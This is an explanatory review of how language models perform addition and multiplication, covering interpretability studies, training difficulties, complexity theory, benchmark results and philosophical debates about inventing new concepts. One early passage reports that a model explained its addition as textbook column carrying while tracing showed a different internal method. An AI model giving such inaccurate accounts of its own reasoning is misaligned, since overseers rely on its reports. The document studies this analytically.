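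"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the estimate had been 88, the same method would have given 85, which is ten too low.

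When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach. It said "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and then said it added the tens. The tracing showed the same two paths as before, not this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to write explanations by imitating the ones in its training text, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights to improve its answers. A model's correct textbook explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated an answer.

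The feature for 6 and 9 also responds in texts that contain no written sum. In one academic citation, the model has to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, where 1959 is the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next number depended on adding the usual duration to the starting time. The model applies one piece of addition to very different material, which makes this feature much closer to a reusable concept than anything in the small network.

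Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. The example shows that a commercial model can add this way, but not how often it does.

### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and concluded that language models have no single procedure for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of Llama3-8B's middle and late layers were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

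The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. Some others respond when the first number is even.

A few neurons can together determine an answer that none of them determines alone. For 36 + 59, suppose one neuron favours sums from 90 to 99, another favours odd sums and a third favours multiples of 5. Only 95 gets support from all three.

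Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. On problems the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The models could still answer many questions because other rules remained. When the researchers instead switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

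The rules also help to explain mistakes. Llama3-8B had plenty of relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of answers. In Pythia-6.9B, these rules accumulated gradually during training. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, or of a sudden change like grokking.

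### One procedure or many rules?

These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as part of a wave with a period of 10. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they were partly describing the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves with the helix's four periods, and using these descriptions in place of the neurons' real inputs preserved about 75% of the performance. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found are consistent with both explanations, since one path handles size and the other handles the last digit.

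*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months as points on a circle and could have answered by rotating that circle, as the small network would. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them in the other direction, it often answered 14, or sometimes 114.

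A group of 28 neurons in one layer does this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons fall into separate clusters, each of which handles one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Each neuron follows a simple rule, and together the neurons in a cluster calculate the sum's position on the circle for that period.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of a more complex one, and in their study about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotating numbers may be one of several methods a model uses, and their evidence for rotation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. They also point out that some small transformers learn a different method for modular addition, called the "Pizza" algorithm.

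The same issue arose with the Othello network, where it was unclear whether hundreds of local rules amounted to one procedure. In the network that adds modulo 113, a few lines of trigonometry explain almost everything the network does. The helix is the best candidate for a similarly short explanation of addition in language models, but it is incomplete. GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and a model that followed the helix exactly would not.

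### Why different models use similar codes

Many language models represent numbers with codes that have periods of 2, 5 and 10. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that Štefánik and colleagues found similar wave-like representations across several families of models. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same periods in many kinds of language model, in much simpler systems that only assign vectors to words, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than their neighbours, and this alone can produce a periodic pattern.

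The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. As a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a number's last digit from the vector that represents its token at the start of the network. A transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM (an older type of network) trained on the same text showed an even stronger periodic pattern but scored no better than chance.

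They then altered the training text to find out what the transformer had learned from.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most eight numbers per passage | 77 |
| At most one number per passage | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
| Numbers replaced at random, with the same frequencies | Chance |

The periodic pattern survived every change, but the score fell as the changes removed the numbers' connections to the surrounding words and to each other. The transformer had therefore learned the code from how people use numbers as well as how often they write them. The code developed gradually, as Pythia's heuristics did.

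Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation for similar patterns in how models represent other words, such as the names of months. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this regularity leads simple word models to arrange the months in a circle, and find that large language models match the prediction.

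The codes also depend partly on how numbers are written in the training data. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, probes could distinguish odd numbers from even ones almost perfectly but were close to chance on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. The last digit of a decimal number shows whether it is even, but not whether it is a multiple of 3. When the researchers trained transformers on addition in base 15, the networks developed codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

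### Procedures that the text never states

Textbooks teach people to add column by column and carry. Models trained to predict ordinary text developed procedures that textbooks don't teach, such as placing numbers on four circles, or estimating a sum while separately calculating its last digit. The models developed these procedures because they helped to predict the numbers that people had written.

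Changing a helix or a feature changes the result in a predictable way, which suggests that the model isn't just recalling memorised answers, even though it may have seen most of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Memorisation also can't explain success on longer sums, because there are far too many pairs of ten-digit numbers for any model to memorise. Bolton and colleagues describe a study in which Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit addition are usually off by one in some column, and that they cluster where the sum is close to the threshold for carrying.

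For example, in 296 + 405, the tens and units columns contribute (9 + 0)/10 + (6 + 5)/100 = 1.01 to the hundreds column, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If noise in the network lowers this to 0.99, the carry becomes 0 and the answer is 601 instead of 701. A noisy calculation would fail more often when this value is so close to a whole number, but there is no reason to expect that pattern from a list of memorised answers.

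But these procedures are much less general than textbook rules. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B often failed to convert its sums back into months when the count went past December. For questions it got wrong, such as "what month is twenty months after October?", the correct sum (here 30) was still present in 63% of their tests. Surprisingly, the model also could not do arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24 when asked explicitly. Nanda's one-layer network, which had nothing else to learn, mastered arithmetic modulo 113 from fewer than 4,000 examples.

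## Why multiplication is hard to learn from examples

Ordinary multiplication is much harder to learn from problems and answers alone than addition modulo 113. Small transformers can train on tens of thousands of correctly solved four-digit multiplication problems and still get almost every new one wrong. The same transformers learn to multiply almost perfectly if the training examples also include the steps between the problem and the answer.

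### One product, digit by digit

Long multiplication finds 47 × 36 = 1692 by working from right to left:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 47 × 36, the last digit of the answer depends only on the 7 and the 6. The first digit depends only on the 4 and the 3, because any number in the forties times any number in the thirties is between 1,200 and 1,911. But the tens digit depends on all four input digits and on the carry from the units.

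The middle columns get much harder as the numbers get longer. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two numbers aᵢ and bⱼ. The total for column k is

tₖ = (the sum of aᵢbⱼ for all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The digit written is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry is the quotient. For two four-digit numbers, column 3 adds four products that between them use all eight input digits, and the carry into it depends on six more products.

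### The same network, with and without the steps

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote every number with its units digit first, so that the networks could produce the answer in the same order as long multiplication. A two-layer network trained only on problems and answers got 81% of individual digits right, but the whole answer right at most about 1% of the time. A twelve-layer network did no better.

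They then trained a two-layer network with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training text included written steps. For 12 × 34, these are 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted another eight tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network had to keep predicting the answer from fewer and fewer written steps, so it learned to compute the missing steps in its activations. It answered all 1,000 test problems correctly.

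In this network's first layer, each attention head usually takes information from just two digits, one from each number, and stores it at the current position in the text. When the network predicts a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieves the stored pairs it needs for that column. For column 2, these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the pairs that determine the carry. The attention head outputs a weighted average of the two digits' vectors, which is enough to identify the pair, although Bai and colleagues describe the network as storing products. The network represents single digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, like the codes that language models use for addition.

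Linear probes recovered the column totals much more accurately from this network than from the one trained only on answers. To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues returned to training on problems and answers, but added a second target. At each digit of the answer, two attention heads also had to predict the column total tₖ. For 47 × 36, these targets are 42, 49, 16 and 1. A two-layer network trained this way reached 99% accuracy. Bai and colleagues did not edit the stored pairs to check that the answer changed.

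### Why training stops short

The network trained only on answers quickly learned the last two digits and the first, and later learned the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between, and its loss on them stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help even though a very different set of weights would do much better.

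The arithmetic of a single column suggests why this happens. The tens digit of 47 × 36 is the last digit of 24 + 21 + 4. If a network has computed the 24 and the 4 but not the 21, it can only narrow the answer to the last digit of 28 plus an unknown product. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the last digit of a random product has an uncertainty of 3.03 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a completely random digit. A network that gets everything in a column right except one product therefore lowers its loss on that digit by only about 0.3 bits. Nearly all of the improvement comes with the last missing product, so gradient descent, which works by small improvements, gets little signal from learning the others.

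This is an obstacle to training, not a fixed limit. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) describes work by Qiu and colleagues that raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9%. They combined several techniques like writing the answer in reverse, adding layers and starting with shorter problems.

### Easy digits at both ends

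Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models that had already been trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on between 6,480 and 64,800 products of three- to five-digit numbers. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10% on the middle digits, no better than guessing.

Deng and colleagues explain the U by measuring how well a few input digits predict each answer digit. They replace the other input digits with zeros, multiply, and count how often the answer digit is still correct. For 47 × 36, keeping only the 7 and the 6 gives 7 × 6 = 42, which has the correct last digit. Keeping only the 4 and the 3 gives 40 × 30 = 1,200, which has the correct first digit. But keeping only the 7 and the 3 gives 7 × 30 = 210, whose tens digit is 1 instead of 9. Across many problems, these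 shortcuts predict the first and last digits well and the middle digits badly, just as the models do. They conclude that the models learn increasingly complex shortcuts rather than the algorithm for multiplication.

The match is good evidence about the order in which models learn the digits, but weaker evidence about what they eventually learn. Bai and colleagues' network with the extra target also learned the digits at both ends before most of those in the middle, and still reached 99% accuracy.

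### What a transformer can compute in principle

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are. To find out whether this rules out multiplication, theorists compare transformers with circuits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) defines the relevant class, TC⁰. In this class, each input length has its own circuit, made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, but the depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path through the circuit, must stay below a fixed limit. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count, and so add a long column of digits in a fixed number of steps.

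Multiplying two whole numbers is in the complexity class TC⁰, according to a lemma in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025). TC⁰ is also the known upper bound on what a fixed-depth transformer can compute without writing out steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves this bound for transformers whose numerical precision grows with input length. Transformers with constant precision are limited to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

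The upper bound therefore neither rules out multiplication nor proves that transformers can do it. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can multiply whole numbers of any length if its precision grows logarithmically, and its width polynomially, with the length of the numbers.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them. Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer solved every test problem after one kind of training, but the same design solved only about one in a hundred after another.

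Wei argues that the difficulty comes from how people lay out the problem, not from multiplication itself. In a line of text, digits that must be combined may be far apart. Wei instead uses a grid with one binary number along each side, and fills each cell with the product of its row's digit and its column's digit. The rest of long multiplication is moving values diagonally and passing carries to the next cell, so every step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of two to six bits. By repeating it, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in any test. Transformers learned the single step on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

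This is good evidence that layout matters. However, the grid already contains every product of two digits, and Wei trained the network on the correct result of each step, so the network learned to carry out a procedure that Wei had chosen.

### What the steps supply

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable dataset that includes the steps of the calculation. A linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of its inputs.

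Such a predictor cannot directly work out whether exactly one of two bits, x and y, is 1. This is the same problem that defeated the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello. But it can solve the problem if it writes one extra token:

- Write z = 1 if x + y ≥ 2, and z = 0 otherwise.
- Answer 1 if x + y − 2z ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Each line needs only a weighted sum and a threshold. Any efficient calculation can be broken into steps like these. If the training text includes the result of every step, the predictor can learn each step as a separate, easy problem.

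Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a predictor needs its length complexity. Suppose a predictor must learn whether the number of 1s in some unknown subset of n bits is odd or even. Methods based on gradient descent need a number of training steps that grows exponentially with n if they learn from answers alone. Even a linear predictor can learn this task efficiently with about log n intermediate tokens.

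Malach also tested the idea on multiplication, using a network with 775 million parameters and no attention. The training text spelled out long multiplication in detail, and each pair of digits to be multiplied was a single token, so the network could learn the times table as a list. It got 96.9% of new four-digit problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in an earlier study.

As Malach points out, the difficulty of learning remains. It has moved into the dataset, because someone has to know the procedure before they can write out its steps. People who had never thought of multiplying, for example, could not write Malach's training text. The theorem shows that next-token prediction can teach a network any efficient procedure that someone can demonstrate, but it leaves open whether a network can discover a procedure nobody has demonstrated.

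The choice of steps also matters. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned models on several historical methods of multiplication, with these results:

| Steps in the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Standard long multiplication | 86% |
| Repeated addition | 91% |
| Lattice method | 94% |
| Egyptian multiplication | 98% |

The Egyptian method of multiplication doubles one number repeatedly and adds up the results it needs. To multiply 47 by 36, it doubles 47 to get 94, 188, 376, 752 and 1,504, which are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times 47. Since 36 = 4 + 32, the answer is 188 + 1,504 = 1,692. Deng and colleagues attribute the method's success to the low uncertainty of each step. The method also requires only addition, so a model could use it without knowing a times table. But the model would still need to learn from somewhere that these additions give the product.

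### Marcus's argument from arithmetic

In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used multiplication to argue that language models do not learn abstract rules. His evidence was MathGLM, a 2023 model with two billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit products right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, but did steadily worse as the numbers got longer. Marcus concluded that the model had generalised from similar examples without learning the algorithm that a pocket calculator uses. He and Steven Pinker had made nearly the same argument in the early 1990s about how neural networks learned the past tense of English verbs.

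A system that follows the correct procedure but makes occasional slips would also become less accurate as numbers get longer, so falling accuracy does not settle the question. Multiplying two n-digit numbers requires n² single-digit products. If each has a 0.6% chance of being wrong, accuracy will be about 86% for five-digit numbers and 68% for eight-digit numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found errors of roughly this kind when leading models added numbers of up to 100 digits. Many mistakes occurred in columns with sums close to the threshold for carrying, as in Wen and colleagues' study of ten-digit addition. Mistakes in these columns were largely independent of one another.

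A model's specific errors are more informative. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smallest answered 2 for 1 × 1. The 32-billion-parameter model got everything right up to 33 × 33, then answered 1,006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986. Its last digit was right, and the error looks like a mistake in carrying. Sato also found a correlation between accuracy and how often numbers occur in web text, of 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that larger models rely less on memory and more on rules.

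Marcus was right that the models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic, but this does not show that they never induce a procedure. One part of the argument is still persuasive. Someone who understands long multiplication can use it on numbers of any length, but according to Wei, even the more successful methods for transformers extended only to numbers two or three times as long as those in training.

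### What current models can do

Language models are now much better at multiplication, but the improvement depends on whether they can write out steps or use tools. In January 2026, Sato tested GPT-5.2 by asking for only the answer. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, then answered 127 × 82 with 10,314 instead of 10,414. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems without written reasoning, but that five-digit problems are too hard for leading models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports progress on expressions that combine five to seven operations. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 10.5% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.8% and Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2%.

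Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found that difficulty depends on what they call arithmetic load, the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. The load is 16 for 47 × 36 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy was often close to zero for loads above 100, whether the problem came as text, an image or speech. The models could read or hear the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the calculation was the main problem.

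Writing out steps lets models multiply much larger numbers. The University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* reports that in 2024 GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while o1, which writes a chain of thought, started to struggle beyond nine digits. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) reports an informal test from June 2026 in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all seven problems correctly in all five attempts. No model had solved the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, in May 2025, but that earlier test used a rounded answer, so the comparison is imperfect. The report also doesn't establish that the models worked without tools, and they may have memorised the product of two such distinctive numbers.

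Bai and colleagues studied multiplication in small networks that could not write out steps. The University of Chicago's account of their work, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, misleadingly describes even state-of-the-art systems as failing at four-digit multiplication. OpenAI's reasoning models had already multiplied seven-digit numbers correctly in *LLM Mental Math*'s 2025 test.

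The limit on length largely disappears when a model can use a tool. In Bie and colleagues' tests of addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. It usually wrote a short program, and its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

### Following, inducing and inventing

A model that writes out long multiplication is following a procedure that its training text explains many times. It can do this for numbers it has never seen, though it may make mistakes. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes an example in which Qwen3-8B had to solve 62 × 79 in the same format as a worked problem. It correctly wrote the two partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After reinforcement learning, it got the sum right.

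Base 7 is a harder test of whether a model can follow the procedure, because the steps are the same but the times table is unfamiliar. For example, 3 × 4 is written 15, meaning one seven and five units. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that R1-14B, a reasoning model, solved 14% of six-digit multiplication problems in base 7 on its first attempt, but 84% at least once in 32 attempts. The answers have about twelve digits, so lucky guesses cannot explain this. The model seems to have a working procedure that it carries out unreliably.

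Inducing a procedure means working it out from problems and answers. Bai and colleagues' networks failed to do this without extra help, while Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that a transformer can succeed under favourable conditions. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.2's immediate answers come from an induced procedure, because its training text contained both correct products and explanations of how to find them. Language models develop their own methods for addition, so they may do the same for multiplication.

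None of these experiments tests whether a network can invent multiplication, because in all of them people chose the operation and supplied either correct products or the steps for finding them. Failure at four-digit products is also weak evidence that a network could not invent it. A learner could form and check the idea of repeated addition using numbers below ten, and still be unable to multiply large numbers.

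## What would count as inventing multiplication

Whether a language model could invent multiplication depends partly on what counts as inventing a concept. In December 2025, the writer Andy Masley distinguished new concepts from new knowledge, which language models produce easily. He asked Claude how many pieces of avocado toast would cost as much as renovating Union Station in Washington, DC, and Claude answered roughly half a billion. This was new knowledge under the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because Claude gave sources for its figures and probably nobody had believed the answer before. But the answer used only familiar concepts, such as prices, toast and division.

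Masley is more doubtful about new concepts, though this doubt rests on intuition rather than an experiment. Training rewards a model for keeping to the concepts people already use, and Masley finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data implied that they exist.

One reply is that people build every new concept from old ones too. A reader of Masley's post pointed out that negative numbers developed piece by piece over a long time. Addition and basic bookkeeping are enough to define them. We can write a person's finances as a pair, with the money they have first and the money they owe second. The pairs (5, 3) and (2, 0) are worth the same, because 5 + 0 = 2 + 3. The number −3 is the value that (0, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 5) share. Any statement about adding or comparing negative numbers translates into a statement about adding ordinary ones.

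The reply is right about history, but it makes the question too easy. If every combination of old concepts counts as a new concept, then a program that combines words at random invents new concepts. Logic has a more exact distinction, between concepts that a system can define from the ones it already has and concepts that it can't.

### Multiplication as repeated addition

Two rules define multiplication of whole numbers in terms of addition:

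m × 0 = 0

m × (n + 1) = m × n + m

To work out 3 × 4, apply the second rule four times and then the first:

3 × 4 = 3 × 3 + 3

= 3 × 2 + 3 + 3

= 3 × 1 + 3 + 3 + 3

= 3 × 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3

= 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12

This is a recursive definition, meaning the second rule uses multiplication to define multiplication. It isn't circular, because the second number gets smaller each time until the first rule applies.

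Addition has a definition of the same form in terms of counting: m + 0 = m, and m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1. The definition of multiplication repeats "add m" where the definition of addition repeats "add 1". People who understand addition as repeated counting therefore already know addition and how to build an operation by repeating a simpler one, so multiplication would be a new combination of things they know.

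### Addition without repetition

A system that can add but cannot repeat a step a variable number of times cannot define multiplication in general. One such system is Presburger arithmetic. Its statements are about whole numbers and can use addition, equality and first-order logic, which consists of "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". These statements can define many concepts. For example, x is even if there is a number y such that x = y + y. They can also define multiplication by a fixed number, since 3 × x is x + x + x.

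But no formula in this system defines m × n when both numbers can vary. Adding n copies of m takes more plus signs as n grows, and a formula has a fixed length. A formula also can't describe a list that starts at 0 and goes up by m each time, then pick out the entry after n steps, because each variable stands for a single number and addition provides no way to encode a list of arbitrary length in one number.

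The proof that this cannot work uses the sets of numbers that Presburger arithmetic can define. *Uniform definition of sets using relations and complement of Presburger Arithmetic* (2016) restates the known result that these are the ultimately periodic sets. Beyond some point, such a set repeats with a fixed period p, so x belongs to it exactly when x + p does. The even numbers, for example, have a period of 2.

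The squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, ... are not ultimately periodic, because the gap between n² and the next square is 2n + 1, which keeps growing. If they repeated with a period of 100 beyond some point, adding 100 to any large enough square would give another square, but every gap from 50² onward is more than 100. The same argument rules out every other period. If Presburger arithmetic could define multiplication, it could define the squares as the numbers equal to y × y for some y, so it cannot define multiplication.

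### How little is missing

Adding the squares to Presburger arithmetic is enough to define multiplication. Since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y²,

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

For 6 and 7, this gives (169 − 36 − 49) / 2 = 42. The system only needs to know which numbers are squares. *On Presburger Arithmetic Expanded with Prime Numbers* (Nieuwveld, 2026) credits this result to Hilary Putnam. A number x is the square of y if x and x + 2y + 1 are both squares and no square lies between them. For example, 36 is the square of 6 because the next square is 36 + 12 + 1 = 49.

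Knowing which numbers divide evenly into which others is also enough. For example, 42 is the smallest number of coins that either 6 or 7 people could share equally. Consecutive numbers have no common factor above 1, so the smallest number that x and x + 1 both divide is x(x + 1). Subtracting x leaves x², and the squares give all the other products.

Multiplication also changes what an algorithm can decide. Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can determine whether any statement in his system is true. Karimov, Luca and colleagues (2024), in *On the Decidability of Presburger Arithmetic Expanded with Powers*, note that no algorithm can do this once multiplication, or even just squaring, is added. They also describe intermediate cases. An algorithm can still decide every statement after the powers of 2 are added, but not after the powers of both 2 and 3 are added. *Undefinability of multiplication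 in Presburger arithmetic with sets of powers* (2022) proves that multiplication can't be defined in either case.

| Added to Presburger arithmetic | Is multiplication definable? | Can an algorithm decide every statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| The powers of 2 | No | Yes |
| The powers of 2 and the powers of 3 | No | No |
| The prime numbers | Yes, if an unproved conjecture about primes is true | No |
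| The squares | Yes | No |
| Which numbers divide which | Yes | No |

A system can therefore become more powerful without gaining multiplication. The last two rows also matter to anyone who wants to remove multiplication from a body of text, because text that still discusses square floors or equal shares may contain enough to define it.

Multiplication is therefore a recombination if the system can already repeat a step as many times as a given number specifies. Otherwise, it is a gain in expressive power. But expressive power is a poor guide to how hard a concept is to develop. Negative numbers add nothing to what addition can express, yet people took a long time to develop them.

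### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning cannot produce a more powerful set of concepts than the learner already has. The psychologist Susan Carey (2014) presents the philosopher Georges Rey's reconstruction of the argument in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*. In this version, all learning consists of confirming hypotheses, and a learner can form hypotheses only by combining concepts it already has. The learner therefore cannot form the hypothesis needed to learn a concept that is not such a combination. Fodor also held that most concepts expressed by a single word, such as "dog", are not combinations of simpler ones, and concluded that they must be innate.

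Presburger arithmetic is an exact case of the first part of this argument. Suppose a learner can form only hypotheses definable with addition and first-order logic, and it receives examples of products. It can find a formula that fits any finite number of examples, if only by listing them, so it could be right about every product up to 100 × 100. But none of its formulas is right for all numbers, however many examples it receives.

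The argument does not rule out inventing multiplication for a learner that can repeat steps, because such a learner can already frame multiplication as a hypothesis, even if it has never done so. Fodor could reply that the learner would gain no expressive power by inventing multiplication. That is correct, but the learner would become able to think about products, which it could not do before.

Rey marks this difference by saying that a learner "possesses" any concept it could come to use, while a concept is "manifest" only if the learner can use it now. Carey considers possession in this sense an empty notion, because it implies that everyone possesses the concept *quark* at birth. She thinks only the expressive power of manifest concepts is worth discussing. Whether a model could invent multiplication is also a question about manifest concepts, since a model that can't yet use the concept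 could already possess it in Rey's sense.

### Carey's placeholders

Carey argues that not all learning consists of confirming hypotheses. For example, an animal that becomes sick after eating an unfamiliar food may avoid it afterwards without having compared any hypotheses. Carey also argues that learners can form new concepts in ways other than combining old ones. She proposes "Quinian bootstrapping", in which the learner acquires a set of symbols first and their meanings later.

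Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, applies this to counting. American middle-class children learn to recite the number words shortly after their second birthday, but at first "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means, then "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". A child who understands only "one" and "two" will hand over a random handful when asked for five objects. At about three and a half, children suddenly understand all the other number words they can recite.

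According to Carey, infants start with no way to represent exactly seven. They can keep track of three or four individual objects, but their sense of larger quantities is too rough to tell 10 from 11. The memorised number words act as placeholders. The child notices that, for small sets, the next word in the list means one more object, and infers that this holds for the rest of the list. "Seven" then has an exact meaning that the child could not have expressed before.

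In Carey's account, multiplication does not require another such leap. Children who understand counting can treat addition as counting up and multiplication as repeated addition. Fractions do require a leap, because division has no equivalent in the system of whole numbers. Carey notes that half of the American students who take the SAT, a university admission test, do not understand fractions and decimals.

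An inventor has to create the placeholders that children get from adults. Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the sun emitted that moved the planets, and only gradually worked out what it was like by analogy with light and magnetism. People who had never thought of multiplying might start with a phrase such as "six bags of seven", which they would understand first as a description of some bags and later as an operation on two numbers.

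### Giving the boot to the bootstrap

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that this process cannot single out the whole numbers. A child who knows the meanings of three or four number words could continue the pattern in many ways. For example, the numbers might start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. At least one child has described numbers that start again, telling an interviewer that they go back to zero after "million and ninety-nine". A child who can rule out such alternatives, they argue, must already have something with the structure of the whole numbers, and so does not need bootstrapping.

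Multiplication has similar rivals. An operation that keeps only the last two digits of each product agrees with multiplication on every product below 100.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, responded with a computer model that learns to count. They gave it number words paired with sets of objects, using each word about as often as adults use it with young children. The model's hypotheses are small programs that take a set and return a number word. These programs combine basic operations such as checking whether a set has one, two or three members, removing a member, and finding the next word on the counting list. They can also use recursion, which lets a program run itself on a different set.

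The model weighs the hypotheses with Bayes' rule:

P(L | data) ∝ P(data | L) × P(L),

where L is a hypothesis. P(L) is higher for short programs that reuse their parts, and much lower for those that use recursion. P(data | L) measures how well the program predicts the words. With little data, the most probable program returns "one" for a single object and leaves all other sets undefined. As the data accumulate, programs with separate rules for two and then three objects overtake it. Eventually, one that works for every set becomes the most probable:

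- If the set has one member, return "one".
- Otherwise, remove a member, run this program on the rest, and return the next word after the result.

For three objects, the program removes two, returns "one" for the object that remains, and then moves two words along the list to "three".

The model's hypotheses also included number systems that start again after a certain point. These had low probabilities because they needed longer programs and fitted the data worse. When the researchers labelled the sets so that the numbers started again after five, the model learned that system instead. This is a good answer to the objection that a learner must have the whole numbers built in to choose them.

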